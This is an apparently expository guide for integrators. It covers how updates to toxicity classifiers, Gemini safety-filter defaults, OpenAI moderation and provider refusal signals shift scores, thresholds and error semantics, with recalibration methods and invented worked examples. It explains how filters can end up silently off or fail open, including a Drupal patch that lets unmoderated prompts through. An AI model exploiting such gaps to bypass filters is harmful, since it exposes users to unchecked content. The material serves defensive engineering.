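| Whole sentences scoring 0.75 or more | About 25,000 | 5,228 |

Pozzobon and colleagues write that toxic prompts fell by 49%, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat that figure. The counts in the table give about 46%, since (21,744 − 11,676) / 21,744 = 0.463. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion, but 46% is the safer number to quote.

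The fall was steepest at the top of the scale. The number of whole sentences scoring at least 0.75 fell by about 79%, and this is roughly where Jigsaw said most of its users set their thresholds.

Scores on an ordinary forum would probably have fallen less. The dataset's sentences were chosen by their original scores, with 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. High-scoring sentences are rare on the web, so the sample included many harmless ones that the old version had overrated. A more accurate version would lower their scores even if it scored real abuse just as high.

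Some of the individual changes fit this explanation. The score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. In the other direction, 232 prompts went from non-toxic to toxic, and those with the largest increases contained obscenities or slurs. Perspective seems to have become more accurate, at least on these examples, but its old and new scores were not comparable.

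Jigsaw announced changes in an online group but warned there that it could not notify users of every model update and that scores might change without notice. Users also could not request an earlier version. Pozzobon and colleagues compared only two dates for this dataset, so their results can't show whether the scores changed in one large update or several small ones.

### Rankings that depended on the date

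The changes also affected comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark, had models continue the same 1,000 prompts and used Perspective to score the continuations. HELM kept the score each model got when it was added, so a model added later could benefit from a more lenient version of Perspective.

In April 2023, when HELM had been running for only about six months, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of all 37 of its models. HELM's main toxicity measure is the fraction of outputs that Perspective classes as toxic. On this measure, 13 models got a different value and 24 changed rank, with first place being the least toxic. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd, although its toxic fraction fell only from 0.107 to 0.090. Microsoft's TNLGv2 7B fell two places with no change in its own result, because other models moved past it.

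Researchers trying to make models less toxic faced the same problem. A method called UDDIA had just been published with an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%, a measure that takes the most toxic of 25 continuations for each prompt. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same continuations, the figure fell to 23.6%. But the published comparison had used older results for the rival methods, and after rescoring, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to them than it had before.

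A business would make the equivalent mistake if it used stored toxicity scores to compare this year's moderation vendor with last year's, and renewed a contract because a Jigsaw update had changed the scores.

### When fewer flags look like progress

In an invented example, a forum receives 10,000 messages a week, 200 of them harmful, and flags every message that scores 0.5 or more. The old model catches 90% of the harmful messages (its *recall*) and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,800 harmless ones (its *false positive rate*). After an update, recall falls to 60% and the false positive rate to 0.2%.

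| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages flagged | 180 | 120 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 98 | About 20 |
| Total flags | 278 | About 140 |
| Harmful messages missed | 20 | 80 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 65% | 86% |
| Total errors | 118 | About 100 |

Most of what the forum's staff can see has improved. Moderators have half as many messages to review and overturn far fewer of the flags. Fewer users complain about wrongful blocks, and overall accuracy has risen from 98.8% to 99.0%. But 60 more harmful messages get through each week, scattered among nearly 10,000 messages that nobody reviews.

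A change in the tool can look like better behavior by users, but the staff can check which is more likely by looking at the share of flags that are correct. If the old model were still running and the number of harmful messages had fallen to about 45, it would also produce about 140 flags, but around 100 of those would be false, so only 29% would be correct. A fall in harm would therefore have lowered the share of correct flags. That share rose instead, which points to a change in the tool.

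A better model would also make flags more reliable. But if the model still caught 180 of 200 harmful messages, the total could not have dropped below 180. A total of 140 therefore means that there were fewer harmful messages or that the model is missing more of them.

The direct way to find out is to read some of the unflagged messages, but a random sample would have to be large. A sample of 500 would contain about one harmful message under the old model and four under the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. It's more efficient to read mostly messages that score just below the threshold, where misses are likely to be concentrated, plus a smaller random sample of the rest.

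### Matching the old flag rate

The quickest repair is to lower the threshold until the new model flags as many messages as the old one did. This requires no human labels. The forum runs both models on the same messages for a while, acting only on the old model's scores, then picks the threshold at which the new model flags 278 messages per 10,000.

A provider can do this for all of its customers at once. In Sift's *Models in Disguise* (2017), the fraud-detection company explains that it often didn't know which thresholds its customers used, so it disguised new models as old ones. For each score from the new model, it found the share of cases that scored lower, and then returned the old score with the same share below it:

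public score = *F*<sub>old</sub>⁻¹(*F*<sub>new</sub>(raw score)),

where *F* is the fraction of cases at or below a given score. In the forum example, if 0.27 on the new model has the same share of messages below it as 0.5 had on the old one, the forum receives 0.5. The formula never changes the order of the messages, so it preserves whatever the new model has gained in ranking them.

*MUSE* (Correia, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at Feedzai, another fraud-detection company. In its example, a threshold of 0.9 selects the riskiest 1% of transactions on one version of a model but could select 5% or 0.1% on the next. Feedzai calculates a separate conversion for each client because the same model's scores are distributed differently on different clients' data.

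This method preserves the workload, which matters to a team that can review only 300 messages a week. But it does not guarantee that the flags will catch as many harmful messages as before. If the new model ranked this forum's messages less accurately than the old one, the 278 flags might include only 150 harmful messages, and the number of flags would still look normal.

Matching the old flag rate also fails if the amount of harm changes between the two measurements. Suppose the forum measures the old flag rate in a quiet week and the new one during a harassment campaign with 600 harmful messages. If it sets the new threshold to produce 278 flags, it will miss at least 322 of the harmful messages. Sift rejected permanently defining scores as percentiles for this reason. It calculated the conversion once, at the switch, and left it fixed so that a later rise in fraud would still produce more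 high scores.

The total number of alerts can also stay steady while results change greatly for particular groups. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) examines a model that predicts hospital admission, with alerts for the top 20% of cases. After an update added new kinds of data, the alerts caught 40.6% of admitted patients, up from 37.8%. But among patients without laboratory data, the catch rate fell from 22.6% to 4.9%. Giving those patients their previous share of the alerts restored their rate to 22.4%, while the overall rate fell only slightly, to 40.1%. In another experiment, the same repair left Black patients with a catch rate of 11.7%, still below the 14.2% before the new data was added.

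On a forum, the group that loses out might be speakers of a particular language. OpenAI reported that its 2024 model did better than its predecessor in 98% of the 40 languages it tested, with especially large gains in Telugu, Bengali and Marathi. Such uneven gains could shift scores much more in some languages than in others. An integrator should therefore compare flag rates before and after a switch for each major language as well as each category.

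### Matching recall on labelled messages

An integrator that mainly wants to keep catching the same share of harmful content needs people to label a sample of recent messages, which both models then score. If the old model caught 90% of the messages labelled harmful, the integrator picks the highest threshold at which the new model also catches 90%. The total number of flags may rise or fall.

The sample must include messages that the old model passed. If staff label only the messages it flagged, it will appear to have caught 100% of the harmful ones, because the sample excludes any it missed. Staff also won't see anything that only the new model catches. They can instead label every message that either model scores above some low value, such as 0.1, plus a random sample of the rest, and weight each labeled message by the number of messages it represents.

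Measuring recall requires labelling many messages because harmful ones are rare. When 2% of messages are harmful, a random sample of 10,000 contains about 200 harmful ones, which is enough to measure a recall of 90% to within about four percentage points. With only 50 harmful messages, the margin is more than eight points.

*FlexGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model that scores risk from 0 to 100, offers two ways to set a threshold. An integrator can use fixed values of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose moderation, or try every threshold on a small labelled set and keep the one that does best on a chosen measure, by default F1. The second method is better suited to the integrator's own standard of harm, because the labels reflect it. But F1 doesn't account for how harmful a miss would be in a particular service, so a helpline for children should replace it with a recall target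 or a measure that weights misses and false alarms by their harm.

### Matching the false positive rate

A third option is to keep the rate of wrongful flags constant. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, proposes this for security products at Cisco, where attacks change much faster than ordinary traffic. After each retraining, the provider rescales the scores so that a threshold of 0.3 flags 1% of harmless items, 0.5 flags 0.1%, and 0.7 flags 0.01%. This requires only harmless examples, which are much easier to collect than examples of new attacks. When Berlin tested the method on held-out data from a public dataset of credit-card transactions, a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of legitimate transactions flagged 0.1005%.

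This protects harmless users from a sudden rise in blocks, and it still works when the amount of harm changes. However, it does not account for misses. Berlin notes that a detector that had stopped catching attacks could still be rescaled this way, so the provider has to check detection separately.

### Comparing the methods

Suppose the new model in the forum example ranks messages somewhat better than the old one, and its main fault is that its scores are lower. The methods might then give these (invented) results:

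| Method | Threshold | Total flags | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, for comparison | 0.50 | 278 | 180 | 98 |
| Leave the threshold alone | 0.50 | 140 | 120 | 20 |
| Match recall | 0.31 | 239 | 180 | 59 |
| Match the flag rate | 0.27 | 278 | 186 | 92 |
| Match the false positive rate | 0.26 | 285 | 187 | 98 |

Matching the previous recall reduces wrongful flags, while matching the previous flag rate uses part of the improvement to make a few more correct flags. If the forum cares much about misses, all three adjustments are far better than leaving the threshold alone.

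None of these methods necessarily finds the best threshold. If the forum counts both kinds of error equally, matching recall is best, with 79 errors. But if a miss is ten times as bad as a wrongful flag, the lowest threshold does slightly better than the others. *Safety-Flag* reports that the best choice of model depends on similar conditions. One model did best when at most 5% of content was harmful, while others did better when misses were penalised more heavily.

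The methods also need different amounts of data. The forum needs about 13,400 unlabelled messages to estimate a flag rate of 2.78% to within a tenth of its value, according to a formula from Correia and colleagues. Estimating a false positive rate of 1% with similar precision takes 40,000 harmless messages, according to Berlin's formula. Sift wanted to match the whole range of scores to within a quarter of a percentage point, so it collected about 300,000 scores from each model, which could take a small forum months.

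A sensible order is to match the flag rate on the day of the switch, which the forum can prepare for without labels, and then set a lasting threshold by recall once people have labelled enough messages. Both steps work best if the old model remains available for a few weeks, which an integrator can arrange by requesting a snapshot by name if the provider offers one. Perspective's users could not request a snapshot, and could recover the old scores only if they had saved them along with the text.

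### Old records

A stored score depends on the model version that produced it, so old text should be rescored before its scores are compared with new ones. If the forum's chart shows toxicity halving in March, the same month the provider updated its model, the chart can't show whether behaviour changed. The forum can rescore the January and February messages with the new model and redraw the chart. If it has deleted those messages, it should mark a break in the line at the update and compare only dates on the same side of the break.

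Researchers using RealToxicityPrompts often kept the published labels for the prompts and obtained new scores only for the text that models wrote. Pozzobon and colleagues found that this made the models look less toxic than rescoring both did. The old "toxic" group probably contained many prompts like the one about the football club, which are unlikely to lead a model to write anything offensive.

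They recommend publishing the scored text and the date it was scored. For benchmarks that keep growing, they also recommend a fixed control set to rescore whenever a new model is added. If the control set's results change, the benchmark's maintainers should rescore every earlier model, and flag or remove those they cannot rescore. A forum can do much the same with a few hundred saved messages, and should also record the model version and threshold with each score. Jigsaw will close Perspective at the end of 2026, making it impossible to rescore text with that tool. Anyone continuing a series of Perspective scores will then have to rescore all the text with a replacement or start a new series.

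Rescoring should add the new score to the record and keep the original. If a forum banned someone in 2025 over a message that scored 0.85, and the same message now scores 0.30, the moderator who hears an appeal needs both numbers. The original score explains the ban, and the new one is a good reason to reread the message.

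## Checking what an omitted setting, a zero or an error means

When a request leaves out the threshold, the provider's default applies. The default appears nowhere in the integrator's code, so a code reviewer won't see when it changes.

Google, for example, offers its Gemini models through several interfaces, which have different defaults. The Gemini API has an older method, `generateContent`, and a newer alternative, the Interactions API. According to The Decoder's *Google makes Interactions API the default interface for Gemini models and agents*, the newer one has replaced `generateContent` in Google's documentation, though the old one still works. Google Cloud, the company's service for businesses, has its own version of the Gemini API.

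### One request without safety settings

In an invented example, a developer builds a story-writing app for children in July 2024. Every request contains a model name and a prompt but no safety settings. Google's filters rate the probability that content is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high, and a threshold determines at which ratings they block it.

In July 2024, Google set this threshold to "Block some" unless the developer chose another. By November 2025, Google had a different default for newer stable models, and by October 2026, Google's *Safety settings* gave a third. A violent scene with a medium rating would fare as follows:

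| Date of documentation | Interface | Default threshold | The violent scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | `generateContent` | Block some (medium and above) | Blocked |
| November 2025 | `generateContent` | Block none for newer stable models, Block some for most others | Shown, if the app uses a newer stable model |
| October 2026 | Interactions API | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later | Shown |

Reading the documentation might not have helped. The November 2025 guide still contained the old sentence about blocking medium probability and above, a few paragraphs before the new default. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* had a similar contradiction in July 2026. It gave `OFF` as the default from `gemini-2.5-flash` onwards, but its instructions for direct web requests still marked `BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE` as the default. (So does a guide hosted by Mintlify, next to a `gemini-2.5-flash`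 example.)

A Gemini module for Drupal, a system for managing websites, also relied on the default. The module sent no safety settings, so jibla asked for them in *Add safety settings support*.

### Why Google turned the filters off

Google has given two reasons for releasing models without default filters. When it released the first ones in September 2024, it wanted developers to "determine the configuration best suited for their use case", according to an announcement quoted in the forum thread *Has anyone tried Gemini 1.5 pro 002 yet?*. The current guide instead cites "the model's inherent safety" and advises developers to adjust the settings only if their application consistently requires it.

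The second reason is plausible for a general assistant. If the model already declines most harmful requests, an extra filter may mainly add wrongful blocks. The reason is weaker for the story app, because a vivid stabbing can suit a thriller but be wrong for eight-year-olds. A filter is also most useful when the model's own training fails. Google Cloud describes its content filters as independent of the model and part of a layered defence against jailbreaking, which means tricking the model into ignoring its safety training. Yet those filters are also off by default.

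Some protections stay on whatever settings the developer chooses. The Gemini API always blocks content that endangers children. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, a guide for its Firebase app platform, also lists cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms with built-in protections. Google Cloud has fixed filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information. "Off" therefore applies only to the adjustable filters, and a block does not prove that any of those are on.

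### What else moved

In 2024 and 2025, Google's guide to `generateContent` defined hate speech as content that is "rude, disrespectful, or profane". Google's guide to the Interactions API defines it as content that promotes violence or incites hatred against people based on certain attributes. "This bloody oven has ruined my cake" fits only the first definition. The difference doesn't prove that the classifier changed, since Google may only have improved its description.

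Google Cloud defines hate speech as negative or harmful comments targeting identity or protected attributes, the same words that the `generateContent` guide used for *harassment*. Suppose a developer had set harassment to strict and hate speech to lenient, to block attacks on people's identity but tolerate swearing. If the developer copied those settings to Google Cloud, and the filters there follow their definitions, attacks on identity would get the lenient setting.

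`generateContent` and the Interactions API report blocked content differently. With `generateContent`, a blocked answer arrives as a normal response with the text removed and a `finishReason` of `SAFETY`, while a blocked prompt sets `promptFeedback.blockReason`. In the Interactions API, both kinds of block make the request fail with HTTP 400 (bad request) and the error code `safety`. Streamed requests get an error event, and background requests end with the status `failed`.

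If the developer moves the story app to the Interactions API but keeps the old check, the app will never find `SAFETY` again. What happens to a blocked request then depends on how the app handles errors in general. If it shows an apology, the request stays blocked, though the child might try the same prompt several times. If it sends the prompt to a backup model without a filter, the requests that Google blocked will go through unfiltered. The app's dashboard would show blocks falling to zero and errors rising, which looks like a technical fault.

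**The blocking method.** Google distinguishes the probability that content is harmful from how severe the harm would be. In its example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability, but a reader might consider "The robot slashed me up" more severe. On Google Cloud, a request can use the `PROBABILITY` method, which considers only probability, or the `SEVERITY` method, which blocks if either rating reaches the threshold.

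If the request omits the method, Google Cloud uses `SEVERITY`. In June 2026, Google Cloud still noted that models older than Gemini 1.5 used `PROBABILITY` instead. The Interactions API also defaults to probability, according to Google's reference from August 2026. The same omission can therefore produce different results. For example, one of Google Cloud's sample responses has a hate speech rating of negligible probability and low severity. At a threshold of `BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE`, `SEVERITY` would block that content but `PROBABILITY` would not. Google Cloud's web console uses only probability, so a developer who tests settings there and copies them into code may get more blocks than expected.

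`OFF` and `BLOCK_NONE` both let content through, but on Google Cloud and Firebase only `BLOCK_NONE` returns a safety rating for each category, which the application can use to apply its own rules. An app that omitted its settings and made its own decisions from the ratings would stop receiving them when it moved to `gemini-2.5-flash` on Google Cloud. If its code blocks content when any rating is high, everything would pass, because an empty list contains no high ratings.

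### Which changes reach code that nobody has edited

Most of these changes came with a new model or a new API, so a developer had some reason to reread the documentation. The story app could not have run unchanged through all three dates, because Google shut down the Gemini 1.5 models in September 2025.

| Change | Where it applies | Can it reach unedited code? |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable filters no longer on by default | Newer models | Yes, if Google points an existing name to a newer model |
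| Default method becomes `SEVERITY` | Google Cloud, from Gemini 1.5 | Only if the model behind the name changes |
| No ratings by default | Google Cloud, from `gemini-2.5-flash` | Only if the model behind the name changes |
| A block becomes an HTTP 400 error | Interactions API | No, the developer has to switch APIs |

Google did point an existing name to a model with a different default. According to Google's changelog, it released `gemini-1.5-flash-002` on 24 September 2024 and switched the alias `gemini-1.5-flash-latest` to it the same day. The announcement quoted in the forum covered the models released that day, so their filters were off by default. In November 2024, Google also moved the plain name `gemini-1.5-flash` to this version. The changelog entry for that switch includes a new limit on `top_k`, which affects how the model picks words, but nothing about safety filters. If the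 story app used the plain name, it would have lost its default filters with that switch, two months after Google announced the new policy for a model with another name.

Google still redirects some model names to other models. Since 8 October 2026, requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` have gone to `gemini-3.8-flash`. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's announcements, lists two more redirections from 1 December: `gemini-2.5-pro` to `gemini-3.8-flash`, and `gemini-2.5-flash` to `gemini-3.5-flash-lite`. The default threshold is off for all of these models, so the redirections don't change it. They may still change how the filters rate content for developers who turned them on, because Google Cloud says that it never updates a released model's adjustable filter but may update the filter for the next model.

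Explicit settings do not guarantee the same behaviour after a model change. On Google Cloud's community forum, the developer ChrisMICDUP reported sending an obscene message containing a death threat to two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, with every category explicitly set to `BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH`. The older version blocked the message, with high ratings for harassment and dangerous content, but the newer one rated it low or negligible in every category. The developer then chose the strictest setting, still saw unsafe comments pass, and fell back on an extra call to Perspective API.

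Filters can also become too strict. On 6 May 2025, Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and redirected the older preview's name, `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25`, to it, even though that name contained a date. Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support* reports that the update appeared to make the filter settings unusable. This broke apps for trauma survivors, which have to discuss subjects such as sexual violence.

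### Three meanings of an empty result

A zero, an empty list or a missing field can mean that the tool checked the content and found nothing, never checked it, or tried to check it and failed. Code that reduces the result to "flagged" or "not flagged" treats all three as safe.

| Tool | Checked and clean | Not checked | Check failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | A low score for a type of input the category supports | A score of 0 for an image in a text-only category | The request returns an error |
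| OpenAI's moderation within a generation request | A result with `flagged` set to false | No moderation results, because the request didn't ask for them | An object of type `error` in place of the scores |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | Ratings of "negligible" | No ratings, because the filter is off | The request returns an error |

OpenAI's zeros are the easiest to misread. Seven of its 13 categories, including harassment, hate and `sexual/minors`, support only text. If a user uploads a photo without a caption, OpenAI returns 0 for all seven. An integrator could take the 0 for `sexual/minors` as strong evidence that the image is safe, when the model has not assessed it for that category. OpenAI tells developers not to send suspected child abuse images to this model, and offers approved organisations a separate classifier.

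A caption makes the problem harder to spot. If someone posts a racist cartoon with the caption "so true", the hate score applies only to the caption. It might be 0.01, which looks more like a real measurement than an exact zero does. The response's `category_applied_input_types` field lists the input types each score applies to. If the list for `hate` doesn't include "image", the application should record the image as unchecked for hate.

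Zeros given to unchecked content also distort statistics. Suppose a forum receives 1,000 text posts a week, with an average harassment score of 0.05. If 400 of them are replaced by photos without captions, which score zero without being checked, the overall average falls to 0.03. Harassment then seems to have dropped by 40% only because users are posting more photos.

Calibration doesn't help with any of this, because an unchecked zero is not an estimate of anything.

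With inline moderation, OpenAI returns the model's answer and the moderation results together. If the moderation step fails, the application still receives a complete answer, but with an error object where the scores should be. In JavaScript, reading `flagged` from an object without that field gives `undefined`, which an `if` statement treats as false, so a check that consists only of `if (result.flagged)` fails open. OpenAI's JavaScript and Python samples avoid this by checking the result's type first.

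Inline moderation also has gaps that produce no error. It covers the arguments and outputs of tool calls that appear in the conversation, but not the tools' names or descriptions. When an application streams an answer, the scores arrive only after the full text is available, so an application that displays words as they arrive has shown the whole answer before it can check it.

On Google Cloud, an empty `promptFeedback` field means that no filter blocked the prompt, but the adjustable filters may have been off. The jailbreak filter is off by default, so omitting its setting is not the same as choosing `BLOCK_NONE`, which turns the filter on to rate prompts without blocking them.

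The simplest remedy is for the application to store one of four states for each category and type of input: flagged, clean, unchecked or failed. Only "clean" should count as evidence that the content is safe.

### The Drupal patch that let prompts through

A bug report from a Drupal user, dudeweb, shows how an application can change from failing closed to failing open. After dudeweb moved a website to another server, nobody could create content that used an "automator", one of the site's automated steps. The software that connects Drupal to OpenAI required a list of moderation results but received a null value, so it crashed and the content was never created.

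That was failing closed, though only by accident. dudeweb then posted a replacement moderation function and credited it to OpenAI (presumably meaning ChatGPT). If the moderation results are missing or malformed, the new code logs a warning and lets the prompt through. A code comment under the heading "HARD SAFETY CHECK" describes this as "fail-open, NOT fail-hard". dudeweb said it seemed to work.

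"Work" here meant that users could create content again, which would also be true if moderation had stopped entirely. It isn't clear that the new check solved the problem. The original crash happened inside the client library, before the new check runs, and the function's error handling doesn't catch that type of exception. The new code also skips moderation unless a setting is exactly `TRUE`, so it may have avoided the crash by never calling OpenAI. Sending one prompt that OpenAI was known to flag would have shown whether the site still had any moderation.

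Another user, nodles, had the same error and fixed it by updating the client library. This is better than the patch because it restores the check. At best, the patch would have logged a warning for every unchecked prompt, and a small website may have nobody who reads the log.

### Choosing whether to fail open or closed

The break-even rule for blocking, *p* > *B* / (*B* + *M*), also applies when a check fails. Without a score, the best available estimate of *p*, the probability of harm, is the share of harmful messages among those whose checks fail. If that share is 2%, failing closed is justified only when a miss is more than 49 times as bad as a wrongful block.

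This seems to favour failing open for most applications, but two things can change the answer. First, users may be able to cause failures deliberately, for example by sending a message too long for the moderation service. If half of the messages that fail are harmful, blocking is justified when a miss is worse than a wrongful block. Second, the application may be able to hold a message for later instead of rejecting it. If a delay is only a fifth as bad as a block, the ratio falls from 49 to about 10.

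| Application | Cost of failing open | Cost of failing closed | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking assistant | An occasional unchecked answer, though the model still declines many harmful requests | The app stops during every moderation outage | Retry, then fail closed with an apology |
| Comments on a children's site | Children may see abuse or sexual content | Comments appear late | Fail closed and hold comments until the check works |
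| Support for trauma survivors | A harmful reply may reach someone vulnerable | Someone in distress gets no reply | Pass the conversation to a person and show emergency contacts |
| Drafting tool for a website's editors | An unchecked prompt reaches the model, but an editor reads the result | Nobody can create content | Fail open for a limited time, with an alert to a named person |
| Photos in a category that supports only text | Hateful images pass every time | The app holds every photo | Use a classifier that supports images |
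| Scan of old posts | Unchecked posts count as clean | The site hides harmless posts | Mark the posts as unchecked and scan them again |

Only the photo row describes a permanent failure. Retrying won't help, so the integrator has to find another tool or knowingly accept the gap.

An application may also need to handle some errors differently from others. A timeout gives little information about the content, whereas Google's error code `safety` means that the filter worked and blocked something. Both appear as failed requests in the Interactions API, but a handler that fails open on timeouts must not fail open on blocks.

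### A short checking routine

An integrator can catch most of these problems by running three checks at every deployment and whenever the model name or client library changes. Running them daily would also catch redirected model names.

1. **Set every value explicitly.** For Gemini, this means a threshold for each adjustable category and, where the interface accepts one, the blocking method. An integrator who wants ratings without blocks should choose `BLOCK_NONE` over `OFF`, though Google Cloud restricts `BLOCK_NONE` to some customers. The settings also have to be in the right place. In the forum thread *AI Studio and safety settings*, a developer whose app had started to break on the word "bikini" posted code with `safetySettings` outside the `config` object. Google Cloud's JavaScript sample puts them inside. If the library ignored the misplaced settings, the app was running on defaults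 without the developer's knowledge.

2. **Assert that the metadata exists.** The program should require a rating or score for every category it uses, and treat a missing one as a failed check. For OpenAI, it should also confirm that `category_applied_input_types` includes the type of content it sent. Google's sample responses for the Interactions API contain no safety ratings, so an integrator there may have to rely on the third check.

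3. **Send one input that must be blocked.** The test should look for the filter's own signal, such as `SAFETY` or the error code `safety`. A polite refusal is not enough, because the model can refuse while the filter is off. The input should also belong to an adjustable category. A request about building a weapon might trigger a fixed protection, which would block it whatever the settings were.

The third check is harder when the filter checks the model's answer, because the answer varies. Google Cloud's samples, all set to the strictest threshold, tell Gemini to be "as mean as possible" and ask for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. In the samples' output, the filter blocks the Python and Java answers, which have harassment scores of 0.72 and 0.46, but passes the Go answer, which scores 0.0003. If the filter also checks prompts, as in the Interactions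 API, the test can put the abusive text in the prompt so that the filter checks the same words each time. If it checks only answers, the integrator should send the request several times and investigate if the filter never blocks it.

A harmless input that must pass is worth adding, because an app that blocks everything would also pass the third check.

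## Updating code that relies on refusals

Many integrators treat a model's refusals as a ready-made safety signal. The simplest code searches each answer for a phrase such as "I can't help with that". A dashboard may count the matches, and a manager may take a falling count as a sign that safety has weakened. Other code reads a *stop reason*, a field that records why the model stopped writing.

All of this works best if a model either answers or declines. In August 2025, OpenAI described a training method that rewards responses between the two.

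### From hard refusals to safe completions

OpenAI trained its earlier models to judge the user's intent and then either comply fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows the weakness of this approach with two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a fireworks material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 fully answered the prompt that reads like an engineering exercise. When the wording was slightly more suspicious, it replied, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

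GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with the new method, did not give the figures even in response to the engineering version. It pointed to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a checklist for the vendor.

The training has two stages. First, the model learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a *safe completion* (general guidance without operational detail) and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each answer by

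*r* = *h* × *s*,

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is compliance with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. An answer can earn helpfulness by doing the task or by offering a good alternative. To take invented scores for a dangerous question, full instructions might get 1 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a safe overview 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. An answer with slightly too much detail might get 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The overview wins, so the model learns to avoid bare refusals.

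OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. The old policy was to refuse requests for "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing. Under the new one, refusal depends on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. A question about car thieves' most effective methods can now get a broad overview. A user who states a clear intent to do harm should still get a refusal, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

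Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each. Their cleanest comparison used two models that differed only in safety training. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve legitimate or harmful ends, and about as safe on the rest, though slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored over one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

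Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5 Thinking also beat o3 on safety, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but those two models differ in many other ways.

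OpenAI was testing its own method, so the size of the gains deserves some caution. Whatever their size, an integrator's code has to handle the new kind of answer. Refusals may also become harder to recognise. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that doesn't change which requests a model refuses, but steers its refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

### What a refusal count misses

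The fireworks answers show how phrase matching can go wrong. A search for "I can't help with that" finds o3's refusal but misses GPT-5's reply, which begins "Sorry—I can't help with detailed, actionable instructions". A search for "can't help with" finds both, but counts GPT-5's reply as a bare refusal even though it includes guidance. Neither search flags o3's full answer, which was the dangerous one.

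In an invented example, a homework app handles 10,000 requests a week and moves from a refusal-trained model to one trained on safe completions:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 800 (8%) | 300 (3%) |
| Safe partial answers | 0 | 400 |
| Full, harmless answers | 9,100 | 9,200 |
| Harmful answers | 100 (1%) | 100 (1%) |

Of the 500 requests that the new model no longer refuses, 400 get a safe partial answer. The other 100 were harmless, perhaps ordinary chemistry homework, and get a full answer. But the team sees only that refusals have dropped by more than 60%. If it concludes that the new model is less safe and goes back to the old one, students lose 500 useful answers a week without making anyone safer.

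A more elaborate metric can also be misleading. Suppose the team estimates the share of dangerous requests that the model refuses by dividing the number of refusals by the total number of refusals and harmful answers. The estimate falls from 800/900 (89%) to 300/400 (75%), even though the number of harmful answers is still 100.

The count can also miss a real decline in safety. If the new model gave 200 harmful answers instead of 100, the dashboard would still show 3%. If 250 of the partial answers contained "can't help with", a loose phrase match would report 5.5%. The dashboard would count those answers as successes even if some apologised and then revealed too much.

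Refusal rates also vary widely between related models. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the combined rate of refusals and safe completions on a test of practical biology knowledge was 0.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 8.3% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 30% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI says the 30% rate explains an apparent dip in GPT-5.2 Thinking's score, so a change in refusals can look like a change in ability.

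### Signals in the response

Providers also report refusals and blocks in dedicated fields. The main ones appear in Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, OpenAI's guide to structured outputs, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* and Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, which covers OpenAI models on the Azure cloud.

| Signal | HTTP status | What older code may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: `stop_reason` is `refusal` | 200 (success) | Show a blank or unfinished answer |
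| OpenAI: the `refusal` field contains text | 200 | Crash when it looks for the expected JSON |
| OpenAI: `finish_reason` is `content_filter` | 200 | Treat an incomplete answer as complete |
| OpenAI: error code `cyber_policy` | An error, sometimes partway through a stream | Retry as if the service were down |
| Azure: the filter blocks the prompt | 400 (bad request) | Log a programming error |
| Azure: the filter blocks the answer | 200, with `finish_reason` set to `content_filter` | Show a blank answer |
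| Azure: the filter fails to run | 200, with an error object in `content_filter_results` | Show unfiltered text |

Most refusals arrive in a successful response (blocks in Gemini's Interactions API are an exception), so a monitor that tracks only error rates will miss them. Anthropic warns about this and adds that a refused item in a batch job counts as "succeeded".

**Anthropic.** If a refusal comes before the model has written anything, the `content` list is empty, and code that reads the first item without checking will crash. If the refusal comes partway through, the application should discard the partial text.

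A sample handler in Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* deals with `refusal` explicitly, but its default branch returns the text for any stop reason it doesn't recognise. A handler with the same default branch, written before `refusal` existed, would treat refusals as ordinary answers. Anhaia's *Anthropic Stop Reasons in Production* describes an application that logged a polite refusal as a normal answer and showed it to the user. The default branch should raise an alert instead, as for an unknown category code.

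The `refusal` stop reason may not cover every refusal. Anthropic's streaming guide says the stop reason comes from safety classifiers and the model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text, but Anthropic's billing guide for Claude Fable 5 says both kinds produce `refusal`. Integrators should prepare for either behavior.

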